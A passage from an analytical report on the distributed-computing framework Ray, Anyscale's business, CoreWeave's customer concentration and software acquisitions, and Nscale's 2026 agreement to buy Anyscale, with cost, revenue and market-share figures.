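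The researchers also trained Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on two billion images. Separate encoder models first convert the pictures and captions into numbers, and the main model then trains on those numbers. They compared three arrangements.

| Arrangement | GPUs | Images per second in training | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's standard data loader | 32 A100 | 2,811 | 111.3 | $18,192 |
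| Ray Data, all encoding done first | 32 A100 | 4,068 | 90.3 | $14,753 |
| Ray Data, encoding during training | 32 A100 and 40 smaller A10G | 4,075 | 76.8 | $16,275 |

The standard loader was slowest because the encoders and the main model shared GPUs. Moving the encoders to 40 cheaper GPUs cut the time by 31% but the cost by only 11%. Doing all the encoding first was the cheapest option, so a team in no hurry would have chosen it.

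Other researchers have found room for improvement in Ray Data. Pan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trident* that existing schedulers adjust each stage separately and neglect the pipeline as a whole. Their program runs on top of Ray Data, continually estimates the speed of every stage, and calculates how best to divide the machines among them. It processed PDFs up to 2.01 times as fast as a fixed division did, and videos up to 1.88 times as fast. Neither figure is a comparison with Ray Data's own scheduler.

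*RayOrch* (Ma, Meng and colleagues, 2026) deals with processing documents of very different lengths. Mixing pages from many documents keeps the GPUs busy, but the system must then reassemble each document. In the version of Ray Data tested, this regrouping delayed documents whose pages were all finished. RayOrch records which document each page belongs to and lets finished documents move on. It took 13.1% less time than Ray Data and 29.0% less than Daft, a competing data library. Both research groups built on Ray instead of replacing it, which helps Ray's position but earns Anyscale no direct revenue.

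### The libraries, and reinforcement learning on language models

Most users don't write tasks and actors themselves, because Ray's libraries do it for them. Besides Ray Data, these include Ray Train, which starts a training job on many GPUs and restarts it after a failure, while PyTorch does the mathematics. Ray Serve runs finished models and adds or removes copies as traffic changes. For language models, it can use vLLM, a separate open-source program for fast inference. RLlib provides reinforcement-learning algorithms, and Ray Tune tries many training settings in parallel. In the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray to Deliver a Unified Open Source AI Compute* (2025), an engineering director at Uber lists training models, searching for good settings and processing data among the company's uses of Ray.

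Reinforcement learning, Ray's first use, became important again when AI companies began using it to teach language models to reason. When a model is learning to program, for example, some GPUs run copies of it that write solutions to problems, and CPUs run the solutions to check whether they work. Other GPUs then adjust the model to make successful solutions more likely, and the new version, often many gigabytes in size, has to be sent to all the copies before they continue. This loop combines serving, simulation and training, as the Berkeley students' work did, but it runs on far more expensive machines.

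The solutions also take different amounts of time to write. Suppose 100 copies each write one solution, and 99 finish in a minute while the last takes five. If they all wait for the last one, the GPUs are busy only about 21% of the time. A Ray program can check the early solutions immediately and give the free copies new problems. Some solutions then come from an older version of the model, and training on badly outdated ones can make learning unstable, so the programmer has to decide how much delay to accept.

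Nishihara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nearly every open-source framework for this kind of training used Ray. They are hardly neutral, but Ray's use in building several major models supports their view that it is important. Anyscale lists Zhipu's GLM, Nvidia's Nemotron, Cursor's Composer and Microsoft's MAI among the model families built with Ray.

### What Anyscale sells

Ray is free to download and use, but its users have to start and stop the machines, install matching software on all of them, track spending and find out why jobs fail. Anyscale's main product is a managed service that takes over most of this work. SiliconANGLE reports that customers can launch a cluster in under a minute and use dashboards to find faults. They can also get support from Anyscale, which employs many of Ray's main developers.

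Anyscale also sells a faster, proprietary version of Ray's engine. Dynamic Business reports that it speeds up data processing and inference by up to ten times and attributes this to a rewrite in C++, but gives no measurements. Most of the free version's core was already in C++ in 2017, so the language alone can't explain a gain of that size. It would be safer to treat the figure as a best case.

Customers can run the service inside their own account with a cloud provider. Anyscale operates the control plane, which starts and monitors clusters, while the data and computing stay in the customer's account. A company that doesn't want to send its data to a startup can therefore still become a customer, and can use any discount it has already negotiated with Amazon or Google. Anyscale needed no data centres under this arrangement, but customers paid the cloud provider for the machines and Anyscale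 only for the software.

In June 2026 Anyscale extended this arrangement to Microsoft's cloud with a public preview of Anyscale on Azure (Anyscale, 2026). The control plane is in Azure, and the work runs on Microsoft's Kubernetes service. Blockchain News names two early users, the self-driving company Wayve and the satellite-image analysis company Xoople. Anyscale was therefore selling software to Microsoft's cloud customers while Nscale was renting GPUs to Microsoft.

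Anyscale claims that its platform can cut the total cost of AI computing by up to 90% compared with using separate tools, according to The Next Web's *Nscale owns the power and the data centres*. That is much more than the 60% and 11% savings in the experiments by Luan and colleagues, which came from Ray Data, a free tool. A potential customer would learn more from a comparison between Anyscale's service and free Ray run by competent engineers.

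### Funding, customers and growth

Nishihara, Moritz and their professor Ion Stoica started Anyscale in 2019. Stoica had already co-founded Databricks, which sells a managed service based on Spark, and Anyscale set out to do something similar with Ray. Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, was the first large user of Ray, and Uber and Pinterest were among the next. But Anyscale's market was small for several years, because most companies had no AI work that needed so many machines until the boom in language models.

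Anyscale raised $100 million in 2021 at a valuation of $1 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale Agrees to Buy Anyscale in Push Into AI Software*. Blockchain News puts its total funding at $259 million. The reported sale price of $1.65 billion is 65% above the 2021 valuation, a modest rise over nearly five years in which many AI companies grew far more valuable. Anyscale has about 200 employees in the United States, Europe and India. Its chief executive, Keerti Melkote, earlier co-founded the networking company Aruba.

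Nscale names three of Anyscale's customers: the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, the video-generation company Runway, and Bedrock Robotics, which automates construction machines. Many more companies use Ray, including xAI, Netflix, Apple, ByteDance and JPMorgan. Some of them may pay Anyscale, but they don't have to in order to use Ray. Nishihara and colleagues wrote that Ray drives billions of dollars of computing a year, and most of that money goes to whoever owns the machines.

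In July 2026 Anyscale reported that revenue in its latest quarter was more than 70% higher than in the previous quarter. Some press reports left out that the comparison was with the previous quarter rather than the same quarter a year earlier. Four such quarters in a row would multiply revenue by more than eight. But one quarter is weak evidence of a trend, especially at a small company, where a single large contract can account for much of the growth.

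Anyscale did not publish its revenue. Dynamic Business estimates that it had passed $100 million a year by 2026, but doesn't explain where the estimate comes from. The reported price would be at most about 16 times annual revenue if that estimate is right, but 55 times if revenue was $30 million. The growth rate is compatible with either revenue figure.

### The move to the PyTorch Foundation

On 22 October 2025, Anyscale handed Ray over to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. PyTorch is the most widely used software for building AI models. According to the PyTorch Foundation's *Driving the Future of Open Source AI*, the foundation began hosting multiple projects in April 2025 and now has six, including PyTorch, Ray and vLLM.

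Ray's licence had always allowed anyone to copy, change and sell the code. But a company that controls an open-source project can put later versions under a stricter licence, as HashiCorp did with its Terraform software in 2023. Companies that had built their systems on Ray had reason to worry about this, particularly if a competitor bought Anyscale. Since the donation, Anyscale's owner can't change the official project's licence on its own. It can still keep its own additions private, as Anyscale does with its faster engine.

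Ray's direction depends heavily on the engineers who write and review its code, as well as on who formally controls it. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Red Hat and Alibaba contribute to Ray, but in July 2026 Anyscale still described wider project governance as something it would "seek", which suggests that its own staff had a large role. A buyer would get Anyscale's engineers, its paid platform and its customers. It would not get Ray itself, though it could change Ray's development by giving the engineers other work.

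Ray had 237 million downloads by the time of the donation, and more than 500 million by June 2026, according to Blockchain News. Automated systems download the same software repeatedly, so the number of users is far smaller. Downloads had already grown nearly tenfold in the year before the donation, so demand for AI computing probably explains most of the growth, though Dynamic Business credits the donation with speeding up Ray's adoption.

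### Alternatives to Ray and Anyscale

Ray's competitors depend on the job. For tables and plain text, Spark is mature and many companies already have it. Dask extends common Python data analysis tools to several machines. Daft is closer to Ray Data because it was designed for images, video and documents as well as tables. For ordinary model training, many teams need none of these programs. PyTorch can spread training over many GPUs itself, with Slurm assigning the machines, and Ray has little left to coordinate when all the GPUs do the same thing at the same time.

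Ray has a newer competitor from the PyTorch project. InfoQ's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray, Unveils Monarch for Simplified Distributed AI* (2025) reports that the foundation introduced PyTorch Monarch, a framework for running AI work on multiple machines, at the same conference where it welcomed Ray. The two overlap, so PyTorch users may not choose Ray even though the foundation supports it.

Anyscale also competes with the free version of Ray, which companies can run on Kubernetes with an open-source tool called KubeRay. Google and Databricks have also offered ways to use Ray on their own platforms. A company that spends $50 million a year on GPUs can easily afford a few engineers to run Ray, but one that spends $500,000 probably can't.

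## 2025 to mid-2026: other GPU clouds buy software companies

Other GPU clouds bought software companies before Nscale did. In 2025, CoreWeave bought Weights & Biases, which makes tools for AI developers. In 2026, IREN, a Bitcoin miner that moved into AI, bought Mirantis, which sells software for running Kubernetes clusters. Patience (2026), in *Nscale Acquires Anyscale*, sees a pattern of GPU clouds adding software to avoid competing only on the price of chips.

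CoreWeave offers the best evidence on whether buying a software company brings in new customers. It completed its purchase more than a year before Nscale's deal, and as a listed company it has to report what share of its revenue comes from each customer that accounts for 10% or more.

### CoreWeave's dependence on Microsoft

CoreWeave filed its prospectus in March 2025. Microsoft supplied 62% of CoreWeave's $1.92 billion in revenue in 2024, and an unnamed customer supplied another 15%, as Garfinkle reported in *AI startup CoreWeave files for 2025’s first big tech IPO* (2025). CoreWeave put its reliance on a few customers at the top of its list of risks.

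CoreWeave's dependence on Microsoft was fairly new. Microsoft accounted for only 35% of revenue in 2023, according to the wiki page *Primary documents*, which quotes CoreWeave's annual report. Revenue then grew more than eightfold in a year, and most of the growth came from Microsoft. CoreWeave's customer base changed as follows.

| Period | Largest customer's share of revenue | Second-largest customer's share |
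|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 35% | 21% |
| 2024 | 62% | 15% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 72% | under 10% |
| 2025 | 67% | under 10% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 45% | 20% |

The figures for the two quarters come from CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026), which doesn't name the customers, though the largest is very probably still Microsoft. The largest customer's share of revenue was higher in 2025, the year of the software purchase, than in 2024, and fell sharply only in early 2026. The two largest customers together supplied 65% of revenue in early 2026, down from 77% in 2024, so the improvement looks smaller if one counts both.

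### Weights & Biases and the smaller purchases

A team that trains a model usually tries many versions with different settings. Weights & Biases records the settings and results of each attempt, so the team can compare them and repeat the best one. It works wherever the GPUs are, including in a competitor's data centre. By August 2026 it had recorded more than a billion training runs.

CoreWeave announced the purchase in March 2025 and completed it on 5 May. It said it aimed to add tools for developers who train models and build AI applications. The Information had reported a price of about $1.7 billion, but CoreWeave later recorded $1.03 billion, of which $96 million was cash. Nearly all the rest was CoreWeave shares, so the price depended on their value. The $1.65 billion reported for Anyscale also comes from the press, and Nscale could eventually record a different figure in its accounts.

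CoreWeave also broke down the price in its accounts. It valued the technology at $162 million, the brand at $10 million and the existing customer relationships at $36 million, or 3.5% of the price. Another $793 million was goodwill, the part of a price that a buyer can't assign to specific assets. CoreWeave attributed this mainly to the staff and to the expected benefits of combining the two companies' technology. The $36 million covers only what those customers were likely to pay for the software they already used, not any GPUs they might rent later. Still, the breakdown suggests that CoreWeave was paying mostly for engineers and future products.

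The purchase also cost CoreWeave only about half of its 2024 revenue, while the reported price for Anyscale was 50 times Nscale's 2025 revenue.

CoreWeave bought three smaller software companies in autumn 2025. OpenPipe helps developers train AI agents through reinforcement learning. Marimo makes an open-source notebook, a document in which programmers write and run Python code in small steps. Monolith, a London company, builds AI models that predict the results of engineering tests, so that a carmaker can run fewer physical tests. CoreWeave's purchases other than Weights & Biases account for $308 million of the goodwill on its books, so these three deals were modest even combined.

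The purchases fit together as a product. On CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Michael Intrator described a cycle in which a customer deploys a model, monitors it with Weights & Biases, improves it through reinforcement learning and deploys the new version. Every round uses more computing. Monolith's engineers work directly with customers such as Nissan and the car-parts maker ZF, neither of which is an AI laboratory.

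### What reduced the dependence

CoreWeave's dependence on its largest customer declined first in its backlog, mostly because of contracts with OpenAI and Meta. That customer's share of the backlog fell from 85% to 35% during 2025 and was already down to 50% by the middle of the year, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *CoreWeave, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call* (2025).

In the third quarter of 2025, CoreWeave's backlog rose from $30 billion to $55.6 billion. Fortune (2025) attributed the rise to Meta, OpenAI and Poolside, a French AI startup. CoreWeave (2025) valued the Meta contract at up to $14.2 billion and the new OpenAI contract at up to $6.5 billion. At their full values, these two contracts make up about four fifths of the increase.

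OpenAI had already committed about $15.9 billion before that quarter. Half of the mid-2025 backlog was about $15 billion, so OpenAI had probably replaced Microsoft as the largest customer in it. CoreWeave had become less dependent on Microsoft by adding a second giant customer.

The order of events also makes it unlikely that the software purchases brought in OpenAI. OpenAI signed its first contract with CoreWeave in March 2025, two months before CoreWeave owned Weights & Biases. As part of that agreement, CoreWeave gave OpenAI $350 million of its own shares, about a third of what it paid for Weights & Biases. The shares helped secure a contract worth many times their value.

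CoreWeave's software probably also helps it win large contracts to some extent, by attracting customers who want reliability as well as capacity. But the software that matters most to an AI laboratory keeps thousands of GPUs working together, and CoreWeave had developed much of that itself before it bought any developer tools.

Revenue followed more slowly. Between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, its quarterly revenue rose from $982 million to $2.08 billion. The largest customer's payments rose from about $707 million to $935 million, but that customer's share of revenue fell because revenue from all other customers grew faster, rising by about $868 million. The second-largest customer alone accounted for 37% to 48% of that $868 million increase.

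The remaining 35% of revenue, about $727 million, came from customers that each supplied less than 10%. They had paid at most $275 million a year earlier, so CoreWeave's business had broadened beyond its top two customers. But the group could include OpenAI or Meta, whichever was not the second-largest customer, and as few as four or five companies could account for the full amount.

CoreWeave was probably gaining a third large customer. At the end of March, one company owed it about $466 million, or 22% of all unpaid customer bills, despite supplying less than a tenth of first-quarter revenue. The amount owed was more than twice the most that company could have contributed to revenue in the quarter. CoreWeave often bills in advance, so the most likely explanation is a big contract that had only just started.

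CoreWeave will therefore depend on a few companies for years. At the end of March 2026, it had $98.8 billion of contracted services left to deliver, and it expected to earn 36% of that within two years and 39% in the two years after. In its annual report, quoted in *Primary documents*, CoreWeave predicts that customer concentration will continue because its contracts with the largest customers are so long. It added over $25 billion of new commitments in July and early August. Its latest quarterly revenue, for July to September, was $3.66 billion, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*.

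### How much the software earns

CoreWeave doesn't report software revenue separately. It treats the whole company as one business in its accounts, and says only that Weights & Biases' results are too small to matter to the total. That was still true almost a year after the purchase.

On its August 2026 earnings call, CoreWeave put its annual recurring revenue from storage, CPUs, networking and software at more than $400 million, which is the closest figure to software revenue alone. That was roughly 4% of its total revenue, then running at about $10.4 billion a year, so software's share must have been smaller.

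CoreWeave's managed inference business was growing much faster. Within a few months of launch, it had signed up customers worth more than $100 million a year, up from $1 million. CoreWeave expected that figure to reach at least $250 million by the end of 2026, or about 1.3% of the roughly $19 billion in annualized total revenue it expected by then. Early customers include Grammarly, the writing-assistant company.

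Customers with long-term commitments supplied 98% of CoreWeave's revenue in both the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, so a year of owning developer tools had not moved much of the business to short rentals. The figure doesn't measure software sales exactly, because some software customers may also have signed long-term commitments.

Intrator's claim is more limited, and the figures don't contradict it. He told investors that the developer services have a wider range of customers than the core cloud, and that today's developers will be "the AI cloud infrastructure customers of tomorrow". Software would then add customers first and diversify revenue later. CoreWeave didn't say on the call how many Weights & Biases customers have gone on to rent GPUs, a figure that could support this claim. It did name many new users from outside the AI industry, including Caterpillar and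 the trading firms Flow Traders and IMC.

Intrator said that only a shortage of available capacity was holding back inference, because several customers wanted each new GPU. CoreWeave can also rent the same chip to an AI laboratory for five years, so it plans to use many older GPUs for inference once their first contracts end and customers' payments have repaid the loans.

Borrowing for shorter contracts was becoming possible by the summer. In August, CoreWeave completed its first publicly syndicated loan to include some of these contracts, and said this would let it expand inference faster. But the market soon worsened. By November, some of CoreWeave's bonds were yielding more than 16%, and its finance chief said new debt would be tied to a set of contracts, according to Wheatley. A GPU cloud that sells mainly to small customers would find it especially hard to borrow in such a market.

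### Nebius, IREN and others

Nebius, an Amsterdam company, came out of the Russian internet group Yandex and inherited many of its engineers, so it built most of its software itself. In November 2025 it introduced Token Factory, a service for running and adapting open models. In early 2026 it agreed to buy Tavily, which provides web search for AI agents. Its largest deals were still for GPU capacity. Microsoft signed a contract worth at least $17.4 billion in September 2025, and Meta signed one worth about $3 billion two months later.

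IREN resembles Nscale more closely. Both grew out of Bitcoin mining and signed multi-billion-dollar contracts with Microsoft before buying a software company. IREN bought Mirantis, which helps companies run Kubernetes, a lower layer of software than Ray, on their own machines or a provider's. The purchase is too recent to show whether Mirantis customers will rent IREN's GPUs.

Together AI moved in the opposite direction, first selling inference and fine-tuning of open models to developers and later adding more of its own computing capacity. It therefore had many small customers from the start, but had to finance GPUs without a Microsoft contract to borrow against. Crusoe, which builds data centres and rents out GPUs, bought Atero in 2025 for software that makes better use of GPU memory. Crusoe's best-known project is still the campus in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle provides computing for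 OpenAI.

### Nvidia and Run:ai

The chip maker Nvidia took a similar step in December 2024, when it completed its purchase of the Israeli company Run:ai for a reported $700 million. Run:ai's software treats a company's GPUs as a shared pool. If one team is using only six of the ten GPUs set aside for it, another team can borrow the other four and return them when the first team needs them. The software can also divide a single GPU among several small jobs.

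Using Nvidia's chips better makes each one worth more, though a customer then needs fewer of them for the same work. That was less of a concern for Nvidia because it was selling all the chips it could get made. European regulators had examined whether Nvidia could use the purchase to shut out rival chips, and cleared it without conditions. In 2025 Nvidia released Run:ai's scheduler, which assigns the GPUs, as open-source software.

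Nvidia could afford to give Run:ai away because it earns its money on hardware, and it still sells the chips when developers use the software in almost any data centre. A GPU cloud can also offer software cheaply to attract customers to its machines, but it earns nothing from the hardware if they run that software somewhere else.

### Selling capacity and leaving out the software

Some providers concentrate on capacity and leave the software to the customer. Core Scientific, which also once specialized in Bitcoin mining, leases buildings and power to CoreWeave, which brings its own GPUs. IREN's $9.7 billion contract with Microsoft, signed before it bought Mirantis, was similar, except that IREN also supplied the GPUs.

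This can be a sensible choice, because selling to many smaller customers is expensive. CoreWeave's sales and marketing costs rose from $11 million to $69 million a quarter between early 2025 and early 2026, while its revenue only doubled. It spent another $104 million a quarter on research and development. A provider of bare capacity could avoid much of this spending, although CoreWeave didn't spend all of it on reaching smaller customers.

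Unlike startups that use a few GPUs at a time, large customers can also help to finance data centres by paying in advance. Microsoft agreed to pay IREN 20% of its contract in advance. At the end of March 2026, CoreWeave had $7.5 billion of deferred revenue, mostly money that customers had paid or owed for services still to come. That was more than its shareholders' equity of $4.8 billion. Wheatley reports that CoreWeave expected advance payments and hardware partners to cover most of its capital needs in 2027.

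Futurum's *CoreWeave Q2 FY 2026* (2026) argues that providers with software can earn more lasting profits than those that sell only capacity. The quarter it analyses is weak evidence for that, because the chip shortage was helping all providers. CoreWeave raised its prices by about 25% in July 2026, and when an analyst asked why its new contracts had better margins, Intrator said the causes were hard to separate.

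Selling only capacity will be riskier when chips are plentiful and the first contracts run out. A provider without its own inference service will then have to find another large tenant for its old GPUs, because it can't use them to serve many small customers. In 2026 such tenants were still available even for old equipment. CoreWeave, for example, signed a contract that runs into 2029 for A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020.

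## July 2026: Nscale agrees to buy Anyscale, and why

On 30 July 2026, Nscale and Anyscale announced an agreement that commits both companies to the sale if certain conditions are met. Nscale said these included regulatory approval, and it expected to complete the purchase in the second half of the year. Until then, the companies would remain separate, each with its own staff and contracts. Some coverage, including SiliconANGLE's in August, described Anyscale as if Nscale already owned it.

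All of Anyscale's staff of about 200 are to join Nscale. Anyscale will keep its brand and its existing customers, who can keep running their work on any cloud they like. They will also be able to run it on Nscale's machines "over time", but Nscale gave no date. Nscale promised to join the PyTorch Foundation, which has governed Ray since 2025. Anyscale said Nscale would join as a platinum member, the top tier.

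Patience, the Futurum analyst, inferred from the undisclosed terms that the deal probably fell below the major antitrust thresholds. But private companies can keep a price secret whatever its size, and American law generally requires companies to notify the authorities of deals much smaller than $1.65 billion. He may still be right that regulators would not object, since Nscale and Anyscale sold mostly different things and barely competed.

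### The price

Bloomberg's figure of $1.65 billion came from one person familiar with the deal, and Nscale declined to give the terms, as Reuters reported. The Next Web and SiliconANGLE both printed the figure in August without saying where it came from, so their reports don't confirm it.

If the figure is right, Nscale agreed to pay about 11% of its own March valuation of $14.6 billion. That is nearly 12 times Nscale's revenue for the first half of 2026, or a little over $8 million for each Anyscale employee. According to The Next Web, Nebius paid $643 million in May for Eigen AI, another company whose software makes AI cheaper to run. Anyscale had a better-known product and a longer list of customers, but outsiders can't tell whether it was worth two and a half times as much without knowing its revenue.

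The companies also didn't say how Nscale would split the payment between cash and shares. Paying entirely in cash would have taken more than the roughly $1.57 billion of new money from the Series C round, and Nscale still had hundreds of thousands of GPUs to buy. In July it had arranged a $900 million revolving credit facility, a loan it could draw, repay and draw again, but this would have covered only a little over half the price. If Nscale paid entirely in shares at the March valuation, Anyscale's owners would receive about 10% of the combined company.

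Nscale seems more likely to be paying mostly in shares, since it lost $1.02 billion in six months and CoreWeave had paid for Weights & Biases that way. Latham & Watkins (2026), Nscale's law firm, advised on both the purchase and capital markets matters. The capital markets advice could relate to a payment in shares, but also to preparations for a listing. If shares did make up most of the price, the $1.65 billion figure is partly a guess, because Nscale's shares had no market price in July.

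### One platform from power to software

Nscale described the purchase as a way to turn "raw compute into an end-to-end AI platform". Its product chief, Dan Bathurst, said an engineer could now use Nscale as "a one-stop shop" for training, fine-tuning and inference, The Next Web reported. Nscale already sold managed versions of Kubernetes and Slurm, along with a tool that helps developers write better prompts. It planned to sell Anyscale's software alongside these products, according to SiliconANGLE.

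Anyscale fills the gap in Nscale's range between plain clusters and ready-made inference. A team whose program moves between CPUs and GPUs would deal with one supplier for billing and for help when a job fails. Nscale and Anyscale would need to do some work to connect their products, but they wouldn't need new technology.

Anyscale's founders argue that AI software now has to account for how a data centre's machines are wired together, how they differ and how they fail, so the same company should design the software and hardware together. They add that Nscale was among the first companies to install Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 systems in large numbers. Each system is a rack of 72 GPUs, and the links inside the rack are much faster than the network between racks.

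Suppose a training job needs 64 GPUs and fits in one rack. A scheduler without information about rack boundaries might still split it evenly between two. If each step takes one second of calculation, plus 0.1 seconds to exchange results within a rack or 0.5 seconds between racks, the split job takes 1.5 seconds a step instead of 1.1. Putting it in one rack would cut the time, and the cost, by 27%. These numbers are illustrative, but bad placement wastes more time and money as the GPUs exchange more data.

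Anticipating failures can also save money. Suppose a job on 1,000 GPUs saves its progress once an hour. A sudden failure destroys half an hour of work on average, or 500 GPU-hours, which cost $2,000 at $4.00 per GPU-hour. The company that runs the building can sometimes detect a problem early, for example when a cooling pump slows down. If that warning reaches the scheduler in time, the job can save its progress and move to other machines before the failure.

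Neither company published a benchmark for any of this. The technology news site BTW Media calls joint design credible but still a hypothesis, and doubts that it requires a purchase. Cloud providers already publish details of their hardware that schedulers can read, and engineers improve Ray without working for the company that owns the machines. Anyscale's own announcement supports the objection, since it credits Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and others with helping over the past year to improve "topology-aware scheduling", the technique that would keep the 64-GPU job in one rack.

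Anyscale says neither company could do the work "as effectively" alone. This is most convincing for work on failures, because a data-centre company may not want to share detailed fault records with an outsider. Engineers also need large clusters of new chips to test their changes, and Nscale can lend them some. But two companies can share fault records and test machines under a contract for far less than $1.65 billion. Anyscale also plans to put much of the joint work into Ray, where any competitor with the same Nvidia racks can use it for free. Nscale would keep to itself only the improvements to Anyscale's paid software and those that depend on Nscale's own buildings.

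When the software improves, a customer with a take-or-pay contract keeps the whole benefit. Nscale gains if the customer instead pays a fixed price for each finished job. Suppose an improvement cuts a monthly job from 10,000 GPU-hours to 8,000. Nscale can then sell the other 2,000 GPU-hours to someone else, for $8,000 at $4.00 an hour. Competition would eventually force it to pass on some of that in lower prices. If the customer runs Anyscale inside its own Microsoft account, it rents 2,000 fewer hours from Microsoft, and Nscale's data centres gain nothing.

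Nscale therefore profits directly from better scheduling only on GPUs it uses for managed services. By July 2026 it had promised most of its GPUs, running and planned, to Microsoft, which has its own software and pays for reserved capacity. Better utilisation might help Nscale win another such contract, but it would not raise the rent it receives under existing ones.

### Josh Payne's claim to own every layer

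In the announcement, Nscale's chief executive, Josh Payne, contrasted his company with providers that "just buy GPUs and rent them". He said Nscale builds and owns "every layer", which he listed as power, data centres, computing and software.

Owning its data centres was still mostly a plan for Nscale. Deutscher reported that it shared four of its five working sites with other companies and was leasing its Texas data centre. By November, according to ServerNews, Nscale had 1.37 gigawatts running or under contract, including one gigawatt at its own sites and 165 megawatts in colocation. The remaining 200 megawatts or so may be the leased building in Texas. If Nscale builds what it has promised, it will own the sites for nearly three quarters of this capacity.

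Payne's claim was also premature about power. The private gas-fired grid on the Monarch campus in West Virginia was not due to reach two gigawatts until 2028, so The Next Web was early in describing Nscale as generating its own electricity. Nvidia supplies the chips and has no obligation to give Nscale priority, good prices or early access to new products. Nscale admitted this in its November prospectus, according to *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026). Nscale can't own Kubernetes, Slurm or Ray in the relevant sense, because all three are open source.

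Anyscale's chief executive, Keerti Melkote, said the two companies were creating "the first full-stack AI hyperscaler". In March, when it agreed to buy the company behind Monarch, Nscale (2026) had already announced that it was "Creating a Full Stack AI Hyperscaler". That stack ran from energy to computing, without Anyscale. With about 25,000 working GPUs, Nscale was small for a hyperscaler both times.

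Most customers won't care who owns the building as long as their jobs finish. Ownership matters more to Nscale, which keeps the income a landlord would take and can decide for itself when to expand. The argument for joint design also depends partly on ownership, because in a rented hall Nscale can arrange its own racks and network, but the landlord runs the cooling and power supply and would have to agree to share early warnings of failure.

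### Customers who want a managed service

Nscale expects Anyscale's software to attract more customers, including companies in healthcare, e-commerce and robotics. These companies could use the software to process images and documents, adapt language models to their own data, or run AI agents in-house on open models.

Nscale offered bare servers and a serverless inference service, but had little in between for companies like Runway and Bedrock Robotics, both Anyscale customers. Such companies have data and models that no ready-made service covers, but would probably rather hire researchers than engineers to run clusters.

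Microsoft also sells Anyscale's service, and its product page illustrates the market. Microsoft suggests using the service to train models on camera, lidar and other sensor data for vehicles and robots, and to run simulations in thousands of environments at once. This work needs many CPUs as well as GPUs, so it suits Ray particularly well. Patience thinks Anyscale's established customers give Nscale immediate credibility beyond the companies that already rent its GPUs.

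European organisations that want to keep their data under local control are another possible market. Futurum Group's *Anyscale's Strategic Move* cites a survey in which 63.9% of people who make decisions about AI used a provider's managed cloud, and 40.1% also needed a private or "sovereign" environment (one under a particular country's control). A hospital in Norway or a ministry in London might prefer to run Anyscale at Nscale's European sites rather than with an American hyperscaler. But some of the 40.1% only want private computers, and could already run Anyscale's software on their own hardware.

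Everyone else can use Anyscale without renting anything from Nscale. On Microsoft's cloud, Azure, customers start the service from the usual Azure web page and pay for it on their usual Azure bill (SiliconANGLE, 2025). They can also count it towards spending they have already promised Microsoft, according to Stanley in *Anyscale on Azure Enters Public Preview*. Large companies often make such promises in return for a discount. If a company has committed $10 million over three years and moves $2 million of its work to Nscale, it pays Nscale and may still owe Microsoft the full $10 million.

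Moving the data is also a nuisance. A company that trains self-driving cars can easily have a petabyte of video, which takes more than nine days to copy over a 10-gigabit connection. The customer then has to check that security, access and performance are still right after the move. Many customers won't bother for a modest saving on GPUs.

A shortage of GPUs is a better reason to move. Anyscale promised its customers access to "significant compute capacity from Nscale", which was valuable in 2026 to a startup that couldn't get chips without committing to at least five years. But The Next Web objected that Anyscale's customers need machines today, while Nscale's largest planned site would only begin to open in 2027. That site, Monarch, depended at that point on a letter of intent from Microsoft, but the objection also applies to the signed contracts. The Texas chips, for example, were not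 due until the third quarter of 2027.

Even when the buildings open, Nscale will have to hold some GPUs back for these customers' short jobs. Those GPUs can't also go to Microsoft on a five-year contract, which banks lend against much more readily. Neither company explained in July how many GPUs Nscale would set aside or how it would finance them. Until it settles both questions, Nscale can sell Anyscale's software but can't use it to fill its data centres.

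### Microsoft's share and the planned listing

When they announced the deal, neither company mentioned Nscale's dependence on Microsoft or its plan to go public. Nscale did talk about a larger customer base, and it is easy to infer from this that buying Anyscale would make it less dependent on a few contracts. The Energy Mag wrote that the purchase would let Nscale sell more to software developers and businesses, instead of competing mainly on the price and availability of GPUs. The Next Web saw higher profit margins as the motive. Bathurst came closest to saying so when he told Bloomberg that "everyone's wanting to move up the stack."

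The timing of the purchase fits Nscale's plan to go public. Rijo reported that Nscale confidentially filed the first draft of its prospectus on 17 February 2026, more than five months before the deal, and filed revised drafts in May, June and August. The agreement to buy Anyscale came just in time for the August draft. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which advised Nscale on the purchase, were also two of the three lead banks for the share sale. This doesn't prove that Nscale bought Anyscale to impress investors. Its competitors, including some that had been public for years, were buying software companies in the same months.

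Anyscale could noticeably reduce Nscale's reliance on its largest customer in the short run. In the first half of 2026, that customer supplied 52% of Nscale's revenue, or about $73 million of $140.6 million. If Anyscale's annual revenue is $100 million, roughly what Dynamic Business estimated, adding six months of it would have cut the customer's share to 38%. At $30 million a year, the share would have been 47%. However, Nscale can count Anyscale's revenue only from the day the purchase closes.

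The effect would shrink as Nscale finished more buildings for Microsoft. The Narvik contract of September 2025 alone is worth $1.24 billion a year, more than 12 times the higher estimate of Anyscale's revenue. Nscale would need about 250 customers spending $5 million a year each to match it. At the start of August, Nscale's contracts totalled about $51 billion, and Microsoft accounted for roughly 86% of that. Adding five years of Anyscale revenue at $100 million a year would have lowered Microsoft's share by less than one percentage point.

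Anyscale might also depend on a few large customers, in which case its revenue would do less to reduce Nscale's reliance on its own. BTW Media points out that Anyscale didn't publish its profit margin, how many customers it retains or how much it depends on the largest.

Investors may still value software revenue more highly than its size suggests. McKinsey cited gross margins of 14% to 16% for GPU rental, whereas software companies often have gross margins of 70% or more. At a 70% margin, $100 million of software revenue produces as much gross profit as about $470 million of GPU rental revenue at a 15% margin. Anyscale's margin could be lower, and it would fall if Nscale started including GPUs in the price.

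Nscale could go public while still dependent on Microsoft, as CoreWeave had in 2025. CoreWeave presented its reliance on big customers in a better light by telling investors that three of its five largest contract customers had ordered more within a year of their first purchase, for nearly $8 billion in total, according to Fortune (2025). Nscale could make a similar case, since Microsoft had ordered more GPUs from it several times. With Anyscale, it could also address the years after those contracts end, when it will need other customers for its older chips.

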